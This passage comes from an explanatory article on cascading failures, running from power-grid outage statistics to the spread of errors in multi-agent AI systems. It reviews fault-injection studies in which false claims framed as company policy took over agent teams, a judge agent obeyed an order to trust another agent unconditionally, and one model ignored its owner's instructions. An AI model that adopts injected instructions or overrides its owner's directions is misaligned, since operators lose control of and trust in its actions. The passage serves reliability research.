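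An engineer can measure the gain by adding a small disturbance and dividing its size after one trip around the loop by its size before. The result holds only for disturbances of about that size. The retrying database described earlier recovered from a short stop but not from a long one, so a test with the short stop would not have revealed that the loop could bring the service down. Growth also has a limit, which the database reached once every request was using all its attempts.

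### When each failure causes others

Loop gain suits a quantity that changes smoothly, such as a queue or a voltage. Failures come in whole numbers and partly by chance: the loss of one power line may overload no other line, or three. A branching process describes this. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average, and each of those does the same. One initial failure leads on average to λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is

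*T* = 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by λ gives the same series without its first term, so λ*T* = *T* − 1, and therefore

*T* = 1 / (1 − λ)

This works only if λ is below 1. At 1 or above, the series has no finite sum, and a cascade that does not die out by chance stops only when the system runs out of parts that can fail.

| λ | Average total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Standard deviation of the total |
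|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 1,000 |

(The last two columns assume that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when a failure has a small chance of setting off each of many others.)

As λ approaches 1, the same increase adds far more failures to the average cascade. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 adds a third of a failure, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. Few cascades are close to the average length. At λ = 0.9 the average is ten failures, but more than half of all cascades stop after one or two, and a few very long ones raise the average. Someone who watched a couple of dozen could easily conclude that the system contains its faults well. They could also be misled at λ = 1.1, where about 82% of cascades that begin with one failure still die out by luck.

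Recent papers apply the same arithmetic to AI agents. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) treats faults that spread among the changes made by coding agents as a branching process. Its version of λ is *q*κ, where *q* is the chance that a fault passes along one connection and κ is the average number of further connections at a change the fault has reached. If κ is 4, cascades can grow once *q* passes 25%. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) counts how many new claims each claim leads to when agents work together. It notes that even a growing cascade stays finite because there are a limited number of agents and each can take in only a limited amount of text.

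### What power-line records show

Much better data are available for power grids. Ian Dobson, an American electrical engineer, has estimated λ from the outage records that utilities routinely keep. The records give the minute at which each line went out but do not reliably show which outage caused which, so Dobson and various co-authors group the outages by time. An outage that comes more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation. λ is the number of outages after the first generation divided by the total number of outages.

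Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated λ for a grid of about 200 lines that had 396 outages in 226 cascades over nine years. Of those outages, 100 came after the first generation, which makes λ about 0.25. Large cascades are too rare to count reliably, but small ones also provide data for estimating λ, which the branching process can then use to forecast large ones. By their calculation, one year of data used this way gave a better estimate of the chance of a cascade of more than five outages than nine years of counting such cascades directly, provided the pattern of initial outages was already known.

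A larger set of records showed that λ differs between short and long cascades, contrary to what that shortcut assumes. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 outages in 5,227 cascades, using ten years of records from one North American utility. Overall, λ was 0.29. It was only 0.18 from the first generation to the second, then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 over the next three generations before levelling off at roughly 0.75. The records contain 31 outages in the tenth generation after the initial one, whereas a constant λ of 0.29 would produce 0.03 over the whole ten years. An outage at the start of a cascade leads to a total of about 1.4 outages on average, counting itself, while one that happens when λ has reached 0.75 leads to four.

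The average λ may rise from one generation to the next because each loss weakens the grid and makes another more likely. It could also rise if λ stayed constant within every cascade, because the cascades that reach later generations are mostly those that began under bad conditions. Figures for a similar set of records allow a rough check of this second explanation. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reports 478 cascades a year, 101 of them involving bad weather. λ was 0.55 in the bad-weather cascades and 0.13 in the rest. If every cascade began with one outage and kept its own λ throughout, the combined λ would still climb from 0.22 to 0.35, 0.48 and 0.53 over successive generations, which is most of the rise that Dobson and Carreras observed.

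This check has weaknesses. Dobson and colleagues classed a cascade as weather-related if even one of its outages had a weather code, so long cascades were more likely to end up in that group. Storms also knock out several lines without one failure causing another. The average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times otherwise, and grouping by time counts two lines knocked out by the same storm as parent and child. Part of the 0.55 is therefore probably due to weather rather than cascading. The difference matters because sturdier lines would help against storms, while more spare capacity would help against shifting load. Estimates of λ for a group of AI agents will have the same problem if several agents make the same mistake because they run on the same model.

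Load changes λ as well. λ was 0.36 in cascades that began during the evening peak, between 3 and 8 p.m., and 0.25 in the others, so a λ measured on a quiet day is too low for a busy one. The increase can be abrupt. Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002), in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events*, used three models to study a critical load at which the average blackout size rises sharply.

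The average is a poor guide to large cascades, so it makes sense to estimate their probability separately. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, counted generations instead of outages. The probability that a cascade lasted exactly *k* generations fell roughly as 1/*k*³, much more slowly than the steady percentage drop of a branching process with constant λ. About one cascade in 200 reached ten generations or more, compared with one in 100 at peak hours and about one in 27 in storms. A similar pattern appears within a single minute, when only automatic protection has time to act. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, found that 93% of such events took out only one line, both in the American north-west and in New York, but the rare larger events were again more common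 than they would be under an exponential decline.

Estimates like these need a lot of data. Dobson calculates that data on 1,000 cascades is enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. Collecting that many takes about two years at 478 cascades a year. The paper gives 1.3 years, apparently because it divides by the yearly number of outages instead of cascades. A company that runs many thousands of agent tasks a day could collect 1,000 errors far sooner, if it recorded which errors led to which.

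### A threshold for networks of agents

A branching process needs only an average number of further failures, whereas the designer of a multi-agent system usually knows which agent reads which. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use that knowledge to predict whether an error will spread. They follow one false claim and write *sᵢ* for the chance that agent *i* has adopted it. Three quantities determine what happens next:

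- β is the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading one message from an agent that holds it.
- δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in a given round, by correcting or forgetting it.
- *A* is a table of who reads whom, with *aᵢⱼ* = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

Each agent *j* that *i* reads passes on the error with a chance of β*aᵢⱼsⱼ*. Agent *i* escapes only if all of these attempts fail, so its chance of holding the error in the next round is

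*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*aᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already had the error and kept it, and the second an agent that has just picked it up. While the error is rare, every *s* is close to zero. Then 1 − *sᵢ* is almost 1, and the bracket is almost equal to the sum of the separate chances:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + β ∑ⱼ *aᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*)

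This calculation works like the one for a single loop, but starts with a table instead of one number. To calculate the gain, Xie and colleagues replace the table with its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. For long routes, ρ(*A*) is the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows with each extra step. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue in four ways, so ρ is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a manager, a route can continue in four ways from the manager but only one way from a worker. The number of routes therefore grows fourfold every two steps, so ρ is √4 = 2.

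The gain per round is then about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). It is above 1, and the error grows, if

βρ(*A*) > δ

Epidemiologists use the same condition for diseases. According to *Scalable Estimation of Epidemic Thresholds via Node Sampling* (2020), an infection dies out if the ratio of its transmission rate to its recovery rate is below 1/ρ, and becomes an epidemic if the ratio is above that. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sets the threshold for unsupported claims at a spectral radius of 1, using a table that already includes how strongly each agent influences the others.

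For a mesh, in which every agent reads every other, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to runs with five agents. With ρ = 4, βρ is 1.48, about 59 times δ, and the gain is 1 − 0.025 + 1.48 = 2.455 per round. Growth that fast cannot last long among five agents. If each agent starts with a 20% chance of holding the error, the full equation puts that chance at 41% after one round, then 68%, 88% and 95%, and the chance levels off at about 97%. In the experiment, 98.2% of the agents held the error at the end.

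With these numbers, better correction alone could not prevent the early growth. Even if every agent dropped the error after each round (δ = 1), it would first pass the error to about one and a half others on average, so βρ would still exceed δ. A designer would have to lower β or cut the number of agents that read each message. At the fitted δ, β would have to fall below about 0.6% to pass the test, so almost any group of agents that read one another would fail.

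Knowing how far a system is past the threshold can therefore be more useful than knowing whether it has crossed it. In another mesh, a filter on the agents' messages cut the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05. The condition for growth still held, but the gain fell from 1.68 to 1.15, and 17% of agents had the error at the end of the runs instead of 76%.

The threshold also depends on how agents read each other, which *A* does not record. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that different contact rules have different spectral thresholds. If each of the five agents read one randomly chosen other agent per round instead of all four, the effective ρ would be 1, and the gain would fall from about 2.5 to about 1.3, even though the connections would be unchanged.

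The fitted numbers deserve some caution. They come from 20 runs of five rounds each, in which the "error" was a meaningless codeword, so β measures how readily agents copied a string of characters. Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to four points on a curve, which almost any S-shaped formula could match fairly well. They call their indicator "a theoretical heuristic" and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

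### The chain that should have been safe

A one-way chain is a harder test. In a chain of five agents, each agent after the first reads what the previous one wrote and then writes something of its own, and no message goes back. Many companies arrange agents like this, for example as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. The appendix to *From Spark to Fire* confirms that the chain in the experiment had only four links, all forward.

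No route in such a chain is longer than four steps, so ρ(*A*) is zero. βρ is then zero for any value of β. This is less than the fitted δ of 0.005, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet the final adoption was 92%, not far below the mesh. (Xie and colleagues give 92% for both of the curves they fitted, so it is probably the measured value.) They also built a four-agent chain with LangChain, a popular toolkit for such systems, and seeded it with an outdated notice instead of a codeword. Its final adoption was 89%.

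The formula fails here because the spectral radius describes long-run growth, which sets in within a few rounds when agents read one another in both directions but may never matter in a one-way chain. In the simplified equation, if only the first agent starts with the error, then after one round the chance of holding it is 0.995 for the first agent and 0.92 for the second, so the total nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.915. The error eventually disappears, because nothing can reinfect the first agent once it has corrected itself. But the experiment lasted only five rounds, and with a correction rate of 0.5% a round, the first agent has an even chance of still holding the error after about 138 rounds.

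The branching process describes the chain better. Each agent passes the error to one reader with a chance of 0.92, so λ is 0.92, below 1. In an endless chain, the average cascade would stop after 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 agents. This chain had only five, and a cascade that is dying out can still take over a system that small.

For a chain of five, the sum is

1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ ≈ 4.3

which is 85% of the agents in a single pass. The measured figure is a little higher, perhaps because agents that escaped the error in one round could still pick it up in the next.

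This sum measures reach, the number of parts a fault can touch in a single pass. Reach can be much larger when each agent passes work to several others. Suppose a lead agent instructs three agents, each of which instructs three more, down to a fifth level. With β = 0.92, the expected number of agents with the error is 1 + 2.8 + 7.6 + 21 + 58, or about 90 out of 121. The expected number at each level is 2.76 times the number at the level before, but ρ(*A*) is still zero because no instruction returns to an earlier agent.

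An engineer has to measure loop gain and reach separately, because they need different remedies and improving one can leave the other unchanged. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) showed that the spectral radius of a network, ρ, falls as more of its links become one-way. A team that removed every return path between its agents would bring ρ down to zero, but an error in the first agent could still reach all the others. The team would also have removed the routes by which a later agent could report the error. As far as the public record shows, Knight Capital's router had no loop of this kind at first, yet it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades.

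Both measurements can come from the same table. The series *I* + β*A* + β²*A*² + …, where *I* is the fault at its starting point, counts the routes from each agent to every other and weights each route by the chance that the error survives it. If the sum is finite, it gives an upper estimate of reach for every starting point, because an agent that the error can reach by two routes is counted twice. If the sum is infinite, a loop is multiplying the error faster than the error fades. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a series of this form to follow a disturbance through a group of agents, with a fixed weight of 0.9 for each step. The paper first divides each agent's influence among its connections, so the table's spectral radius is the same for every network in which all agents pass something on. The radius can therefore show whether there are loops, but not how strong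 they are.

How far an error can spread depends on where it starts, so a single number for the whole network can't describe it. An error in the first agent of the chain can spread to four others, while an error in the last can spread to none. The last agent's error may still do more harm if only that agent is allowed to change a live system.

### Networks that depend on each other

Everything so far treats the system as one network. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity from the stations. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and each node in B depends on one in A. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

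Suppose some nodes in A fail. Their partners in B fail with them, which cuts other nodes off from the main part of B. Those nodes stop working, and so do their partners in A, which breaks A up further. The failure passes back and forth until no more nodes fail or no working nodes are left.

For random networks with an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

- One network on its own keeps a main connected part until about 75% of its nodes have failed at random. That part shrinks smoothly towards nothing as the losses approach 75%.
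- Two interdependent networks survive only up to a loss of about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes are still working. Just after it, none are.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this field, describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. This makes it unreliable to raise the load a little at a time and watch for trouble, because a system close to collapse may still look as if it has a third of its capacity to spare. Well-connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but in the interdependent model a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. For the same average number of links, interdependent networks with large hubs were more fragile.

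The model makes the deliberately harsh assumptions that no node has a backup and that every node that loses its partner fails immediately and permanently. In practice, hospitals, telephone exchanges and data centres keep generators so they can run when the grid fails, and a piece of a grid that has separated from the rest can sometimes keep running on its own. The 39% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real system. The model is still useful for thinking about two services that each need the other to restart, or an agent that repairs the service it runs on.

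### When the map of connections misleads

Even a complete map can give the wrong answer if faults do not travel along its links. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested this on models of 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They removed up to ten substations at a time, at random or in order of importance by various measures. For each case they calculated the damage from the map alone, for example as the share of generators that an average point on the grid could no longer reach. They then simulated the flow of power, with overloaded lines disconnecting one after another, and recorded how much demand went unserved.

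Averaged over many cases, the two methods showed similar trends. For individual cases the correlation was only 0.477, so the loss of connections accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures the correlation was 0.21. Many disturbances that cut off fewer than 10% of the generators on the map led to very large blackouts in the simulation.

The methods also gave different answers about which substations to protect. On the map, the worst substations to lose were those with the most connections or those that lay on the largest number of shortest paths, depending on the measure. In the simulation, they were the ones that carried the most power. Losing ten of those blacked out 72% of an area on average, compared with 20% for ten random ones. Hines and colleagues explain that many map-based models pass the load of a failed part to its nearest neighbours.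 Real current redistributes over all available paths according to the laws of electricity, so a distant line may take on most of the load and a neighbour none.

This comparison is between two models, and the true sizes of these blackouts are unknown because none of them happened. The simulation also simplified both power flow and relay behaviour. It still seems the better guide because, unlike the map, it includes the shifting load that drove the 2003 blackout.

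A map should work better for agents than for electricity, because a message goes only to the agents that can read it, but the map is hard to keep complete. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* notes that agents can create new routes or change what an existing one carries, for instance by leaving something in a shared cache that another agent later uses. Agents also respond differently to the same connection depending on what they have already read, so the chance that a fault passes along it can change. Xie and colleagues draw the map from logs of which messages entered which agent's context. Their map would include routes the designers never planned, but not routes that agents have yet to find.

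## Testing whether AI agents amplify errors

Engineers can't calculate whether an error will grow without knowing how often an agent that receives an error goes on to rely on it, which a diagram of the system doesn't show. They can measure this by planting errors on purpose, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between agents, explains that waiting for natural errors is a poor alternative because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study in a system that people are using.

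Suppose three agents prepare price offers for foreign customers. One looks up the exchange rate, another calculates the price and a third writes the offer. A test could go like this:

1. Run the team on 100 orders with nothing planted, and count the wrong offers.
2. Run the same orders with last year's exchange rate in place of the current one, and change nothing else.
3. Check which agents relied on the old rate.
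4. Plant the old rate at a different agent or a later stage, and compare.
5. Give the old rate to a single agent that does the whole job.

If the team makes 12 wrong offers without the old rate and 60 with it, the planted error accounts for about 48 of the 60. That increase alone does not show amplification, because a single agent given the old rate might also make about 48 extra wrong offers. In that case, the team has passed the error on without making it worse.

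Step 3 needs a rule for deciding whether an agent has adopted a false claim, because an agent can use a claim without repeating it. Xie and colleagues say that an agent has adopted a claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without the claim. An agent that bases its price on the old rate has therefore adopted that rate, even if its offer never mentions it. An agent that mentions the old rate only to reject it has not adopted it.

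Agents' answers vary from run to run, so a chance failure can be mistaken for the effect of a planted error. If a team of agents solves a certain kind of task half the time, and an engineer plants errors only in tasks it has just solved, about half of those tasks will fail the second time even if the planted error does nothing. Engineers can avoid this mistake by running each task several times both with and without the error. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps matching records of both versions, but engineers still have to look for the differences themselves. *Aegis* (2026) automates the planting by using a language model to add errors that fit the context to runs that had succeeded. This has produced 9,533 runs labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error, which researchers can use to test methods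 for tracing a failure to its source.

### One agent and its own mistakes

A single agent can create a feedback loop. A language model reads its own earlier answers as part of its input, so a mistake in one step can affect the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

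All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model is right on each turn with a constant probability *p*, its chance of *t* correct turns in a row is *pᵗ*, which falls to one half at

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

With *p* = 99%, that is 69 turns. Falling below one half within 15 turns requires an average accuracy of about 95.5% or lower, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

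The drop in accuracy could have happened because the input got longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the new addition, so an old mistake in the total did not automatically count again. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 with an error-free history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series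 of wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely.

A rough model shows what this does to the error rate. Let *f* be the share of earlier turns that were wrong, and suppose the chance of an error on the next turn is *e* + *kf*. In the long run the error rate settles where *f* = *e* + *kf*, so

*f* = *e* / (1 − *k*)

With *e* = 2%, the error rate settles at 4% if *k* is 0.5 and at 20% if *k* is 0.9. Here *k* acts as the loop gain, and it can be measured by planting histories with different error rates.

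The result was different for reasoning models, which are trained with rewards for success to write out their thinking before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their earlier totals helped at first, but the checking used up the limited amount of text they could take in, and accuracy then fell faster. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped.

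Sinha and colleagues found no references to earlier answers in what the thinking models wrote. The models could ignore those answers because the word list and all the words were still available to them. An agent that has overwritten a file or sent a payment can't undo the mistake by ignoring it, so this fix may not work for agents that take such actions.

There is some evidence of the same effect in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents and estimated the share of them that resembled self-conditioning: about 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). One agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates rest on the researchers' judgement, and an agent that finds a task too hard will also fail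 repeatedly, without its earlier failures causing the later ones.

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described a related effect called "hallucination snowballing", in which a model gives a wrong answer and then produces further false statements to support it. Models at that time usually answered without reasoning first, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

### One false notice in six frameworks

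In a group, an error can also mislead agents that had no part in making it. Xie and colleagues tested six teams of three or four agents, including the LangChain team described earlier, in which 89% of agents adopted an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They built the other five teams with the toolkits MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, and gave one agent in each the same notice. In all five, every agent had adopted it by the end of every run.

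Several of these teams had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but this made little difference, probably because the reviewer read what the other agents had written, and all of it agreed with the notice. Reviewers can spot a contradiction, but they need another source to reject a false claim when everything they read supports it.

How the notice entered the system also matters. Xie and colleagues put it in the first agent's system instructions, which a model normally treats as authoritative. In a separate experiment, they sent false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether the team's final product relied on them. Plainly stated claims rarely reached the final product. The highest rate was 46.7%, for the MetaGPT team on mathematical problems, and most were close to zero. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or a similar requirement, it reached the final product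 in 85 to 100% of runs with five of the toolkits, and in 32 to 52% with CrewAI. The five results of 100% are therefore close to the worst case. Anyone testing their own agents should plant the same error as a standing instruction, as a policy and as a plain claim.

Where the error started made a large difference in the two star-shaped teams, in which a manager hands out work and collects the results. An error planted in the manager reached 100% of agents in both teams, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a team of four, a single worker that held the error to the end would already make 25%, so the worker must often have ignored the notice or received no work. The gap between manager and worker therefore partly reflects how often the planted error took effect at all.

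Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. When they corrected it at step 2, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on it. The average was 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts only the work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay in almost any system. It shows how much work someone would have to check and redo, but it doesn't show that agents resist a late correction, as their term "consensus inertia" suggests.

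### Fifteen faults in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. They changed the agents' instructions, rewrote messages in transit between agents, or sent messages to the wrong place. Their main measure is the share of tasks a system still solves with the fault, out of those it solved without one.

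The clearest comparison is between MetaGPT and Table-Critic. MetaGPT writes a program by passing work down a line of specialist agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, with a judge agent that checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. The ranges below cover the two models.

| Planted fault | Tasks MetaGPT still solved | Tasks Table-Critic still solved |
|---|---|---|
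| A plan that cannot work, such as one that uses a missing tool | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Vague or contradictory instructions from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent unconditionally | down to 0% | 6–71% |

Table-Critic recovered from bad plans and confused roles in most runs. Its feedback loop reduces errors because each pass gives the judge another chance to catch them.

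A weakness of the comparison is that the two systems do different jobs. A broken plan may do more harm to a program than to a question about a table, however the agents are arranged. The low scores for vague instructions are also poor evidence of amplification, because no team of agents can be sure of recovering what the user left out, such as when the user asks the system to "organize the data appropriately" instead of asking it to sort the data by revenue.

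(The third system, Camel, solved only 38% of its shopping tasks with GPT-5 and 33% with DeepSeek-V3, even without a fault. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so some of the tasks it lost might have failed on a second attempt anyway. MetaGPT with GPT-5 solved 99% of its tasks without a fault, which leaves little room for luck.)

The stronger model helped when the planted fault was a false statement. MetaGPT still solved 45% of its tasks with GPT-5, compared with 23% with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT keeps all messages in a shared pool, and GPT-5 checked what it received against the original task.

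Telling an agent to trust another agent had the opposite effect. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything from the agent that wrote the answers, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. The system solved only 6% of its tasks with GPT-5, because the judge obeyed, but 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because the judge often questioned the answers anyway. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the software researcher Meiklejohn (2026) concludes that designers want agents that can question what they receive.

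That seems right for messages from other agents, but this order was in the judge's own instructions. Ignoring its owner's instructions happened to help here, but would be a problem in most other situations. The result is mainly a reason to control who can change an agent's instructions and to retest the system after every change.

Repeated, circular and misdirected messages did the least damage. Jia and colleagues could inject these faults only into MetaGPT, not the other two systems. MetaGPT still solved over 93% of its tasks, because ordinary program code, rather than a model, discards duplicates and passes each agent only the messages meant for its role. These faults are the closest equivalent to the retries that overload a database.

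### Chains that weaken errors

Other experiments found that groups can reduce errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) planted mistakes in the answers of agents in six systems. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector that corrected messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found groups of language-model agents more reliable than groups of traditional software agents when some members are faulty, but this comparison does not show whether a group does better than one agent alone.

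*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed contrary evidence. The researchers asked chains of two or three agents about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, using both reference facts and a language model as judge. In the main experiment, the models produced the errors themselves.

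In 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The ratio of the two, about 0.64, is their amplification factor, and a value below 1 means that errors shrank. In two-agent chains it was 0.84. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

- The next agent corrected 35.2% and made another 19.4% less wrong.
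- It left errors unchanged in 21.3%.
- It made 7.3% worse.
- It deleted 11.4%, and distorted or removed 3.8% that had been true.

The remaining 1.6% changed their meaning in some other way. The share of facts that were right fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents remove errors but also remove some correct detail.

Part of this improvement probably comes from differences between the models rather than from the chain. GPT-5.3's average score in the main experiment matches the average for first answers to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for third answers just as closely. So GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first and Llama always third. If so, the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 compares two different models, and Llama might have scored well even without the chain.

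A smaller experiment in the same paper, which changed the order of the models, allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.3's error score was about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it answered last, a reduction of about a fifth. The chain therefore does seem to weaken errors, though less than the headline figure suggests. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.789 to 0.791 for accuracy, about the same as its first answers, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappears. The apparent trade-off between fewer errors and more facts may be due in large part to Llama answering last.

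These findings are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. Models learn a lot about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent can check an earlier answer about it. But their training can't include whether a company moved a data source last week. If only the first agent has access to that information, the others can only accept or reject its report. This suggests asking, for each kind of error, whether any later agent could check the claim independently. If none can, an extra reviewer is unlikely to help unless it has another source of information.

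### What a factor of 17 means

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, compared five designs using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They ran 260 combinations of design, model and task across six sets of tasks. Teams of independent agents amplified "trace-level" errors, meaning errors in the records of the runs, 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

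This can't mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often as a single agent. A team can't fail more than 100% of the time, so the single agent would have to fail less than 6% of the time. But Kim and colleagues discuss tasks where a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time. If a single agent fails 55% of the time, a team that always fails would fail only 1.8 times as often.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) does define amplification as a ratio of failure rates. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and one error is enough to spoil the result. The factor is then

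[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *p*

which is never more than *n*. For four agents with an error rate of 5%, it is 3.7. If a coordinator catches half of the errors before they reach the result, it falls to 1.9. By this definition, a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. The two measures share a name and are not interchangeable, so anyone who compares amplification factors from different papers has to check what each one counts.

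Independent agents also never exchange messages, and a final step combines their results. The figure of 17.2 therefore describes many separate mistakes that nobody caught, rather than errors spreading from agent to agent. The ratio between the two figures is easier to use, because a drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is what would happen if the coordinator stopped about three errors in four.

Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended heavily on the task. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results is better for choosing between designs than for predicting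 how well the chosen one will work. It picked the best design in 87% of new cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

### From planted errors to working systems

Planting an error shows what happens after it occurs, but not how often such errors occur. To measure that, researchers have to observe systems that nobody has tampered with. Meiklejohn summarises a 2025 study, known as MAST, that sorted failures in over 1,600 recorded runs of seven frameworks into 14 types. The most common were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks made up another 17.3%. None of the 14 types is simply a false fact, the error that most of the planting experiments used. Experiments that planted a repeated step or a skipped check would better reflect how these teams usually fail.

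The tests also tend to use tasks with a known right answer, so that they can be scored. Many involve programming, where errors are easier to catch than in most work. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in software surface quickly because a program can check the output. A long plan has no such check, and early errors compound over every later step. The results for teams of coding agents may therefore be too optimistic for agents that plan a budget or a supply chain.

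These tests were also small. The main experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Jamshidi and colleagues used teams of two to five agents, whereas an error at the top of a large hierarchy can reach dozens of agents in a single pass. Many of the results for planted messages are based on 60 runs. If an error never gets through in 60 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, a company that handles 1,000 tasks a day could see up to 50 failures a day if every task were exposed to such an error.

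Most of the models tested are also out of date. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in *Hallucination Cascade* is GPT-5.3, and Xie and colleagues do not name the model behind their agents. Newer models don't necessarily do better. Thinking before answering removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' task, but closer attention to instructions made GPT-5 more vulnerable to a bad instruction. The tests are getting easier to repeat. *When Messages Go Wrong*, published in October 2026, lists several tools for this, including AgentChaos, which alters a model's responses, and ReliabilityBench, which makes an agent's tools fail.

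The agents in these experiments wrote text and code, answered questions or shopped in a simulated store. None of them could damage a system that people depended on, so the experiments measure the spread of errors much better than the growth of harm. A company can come closer to measuring harm by planting errors in an isolated copy of its own system and counting what the agents do next, such as issuing refunds, deleting files or restarting servers.

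## Checking whether AI agents spread harmful behaviour to one another

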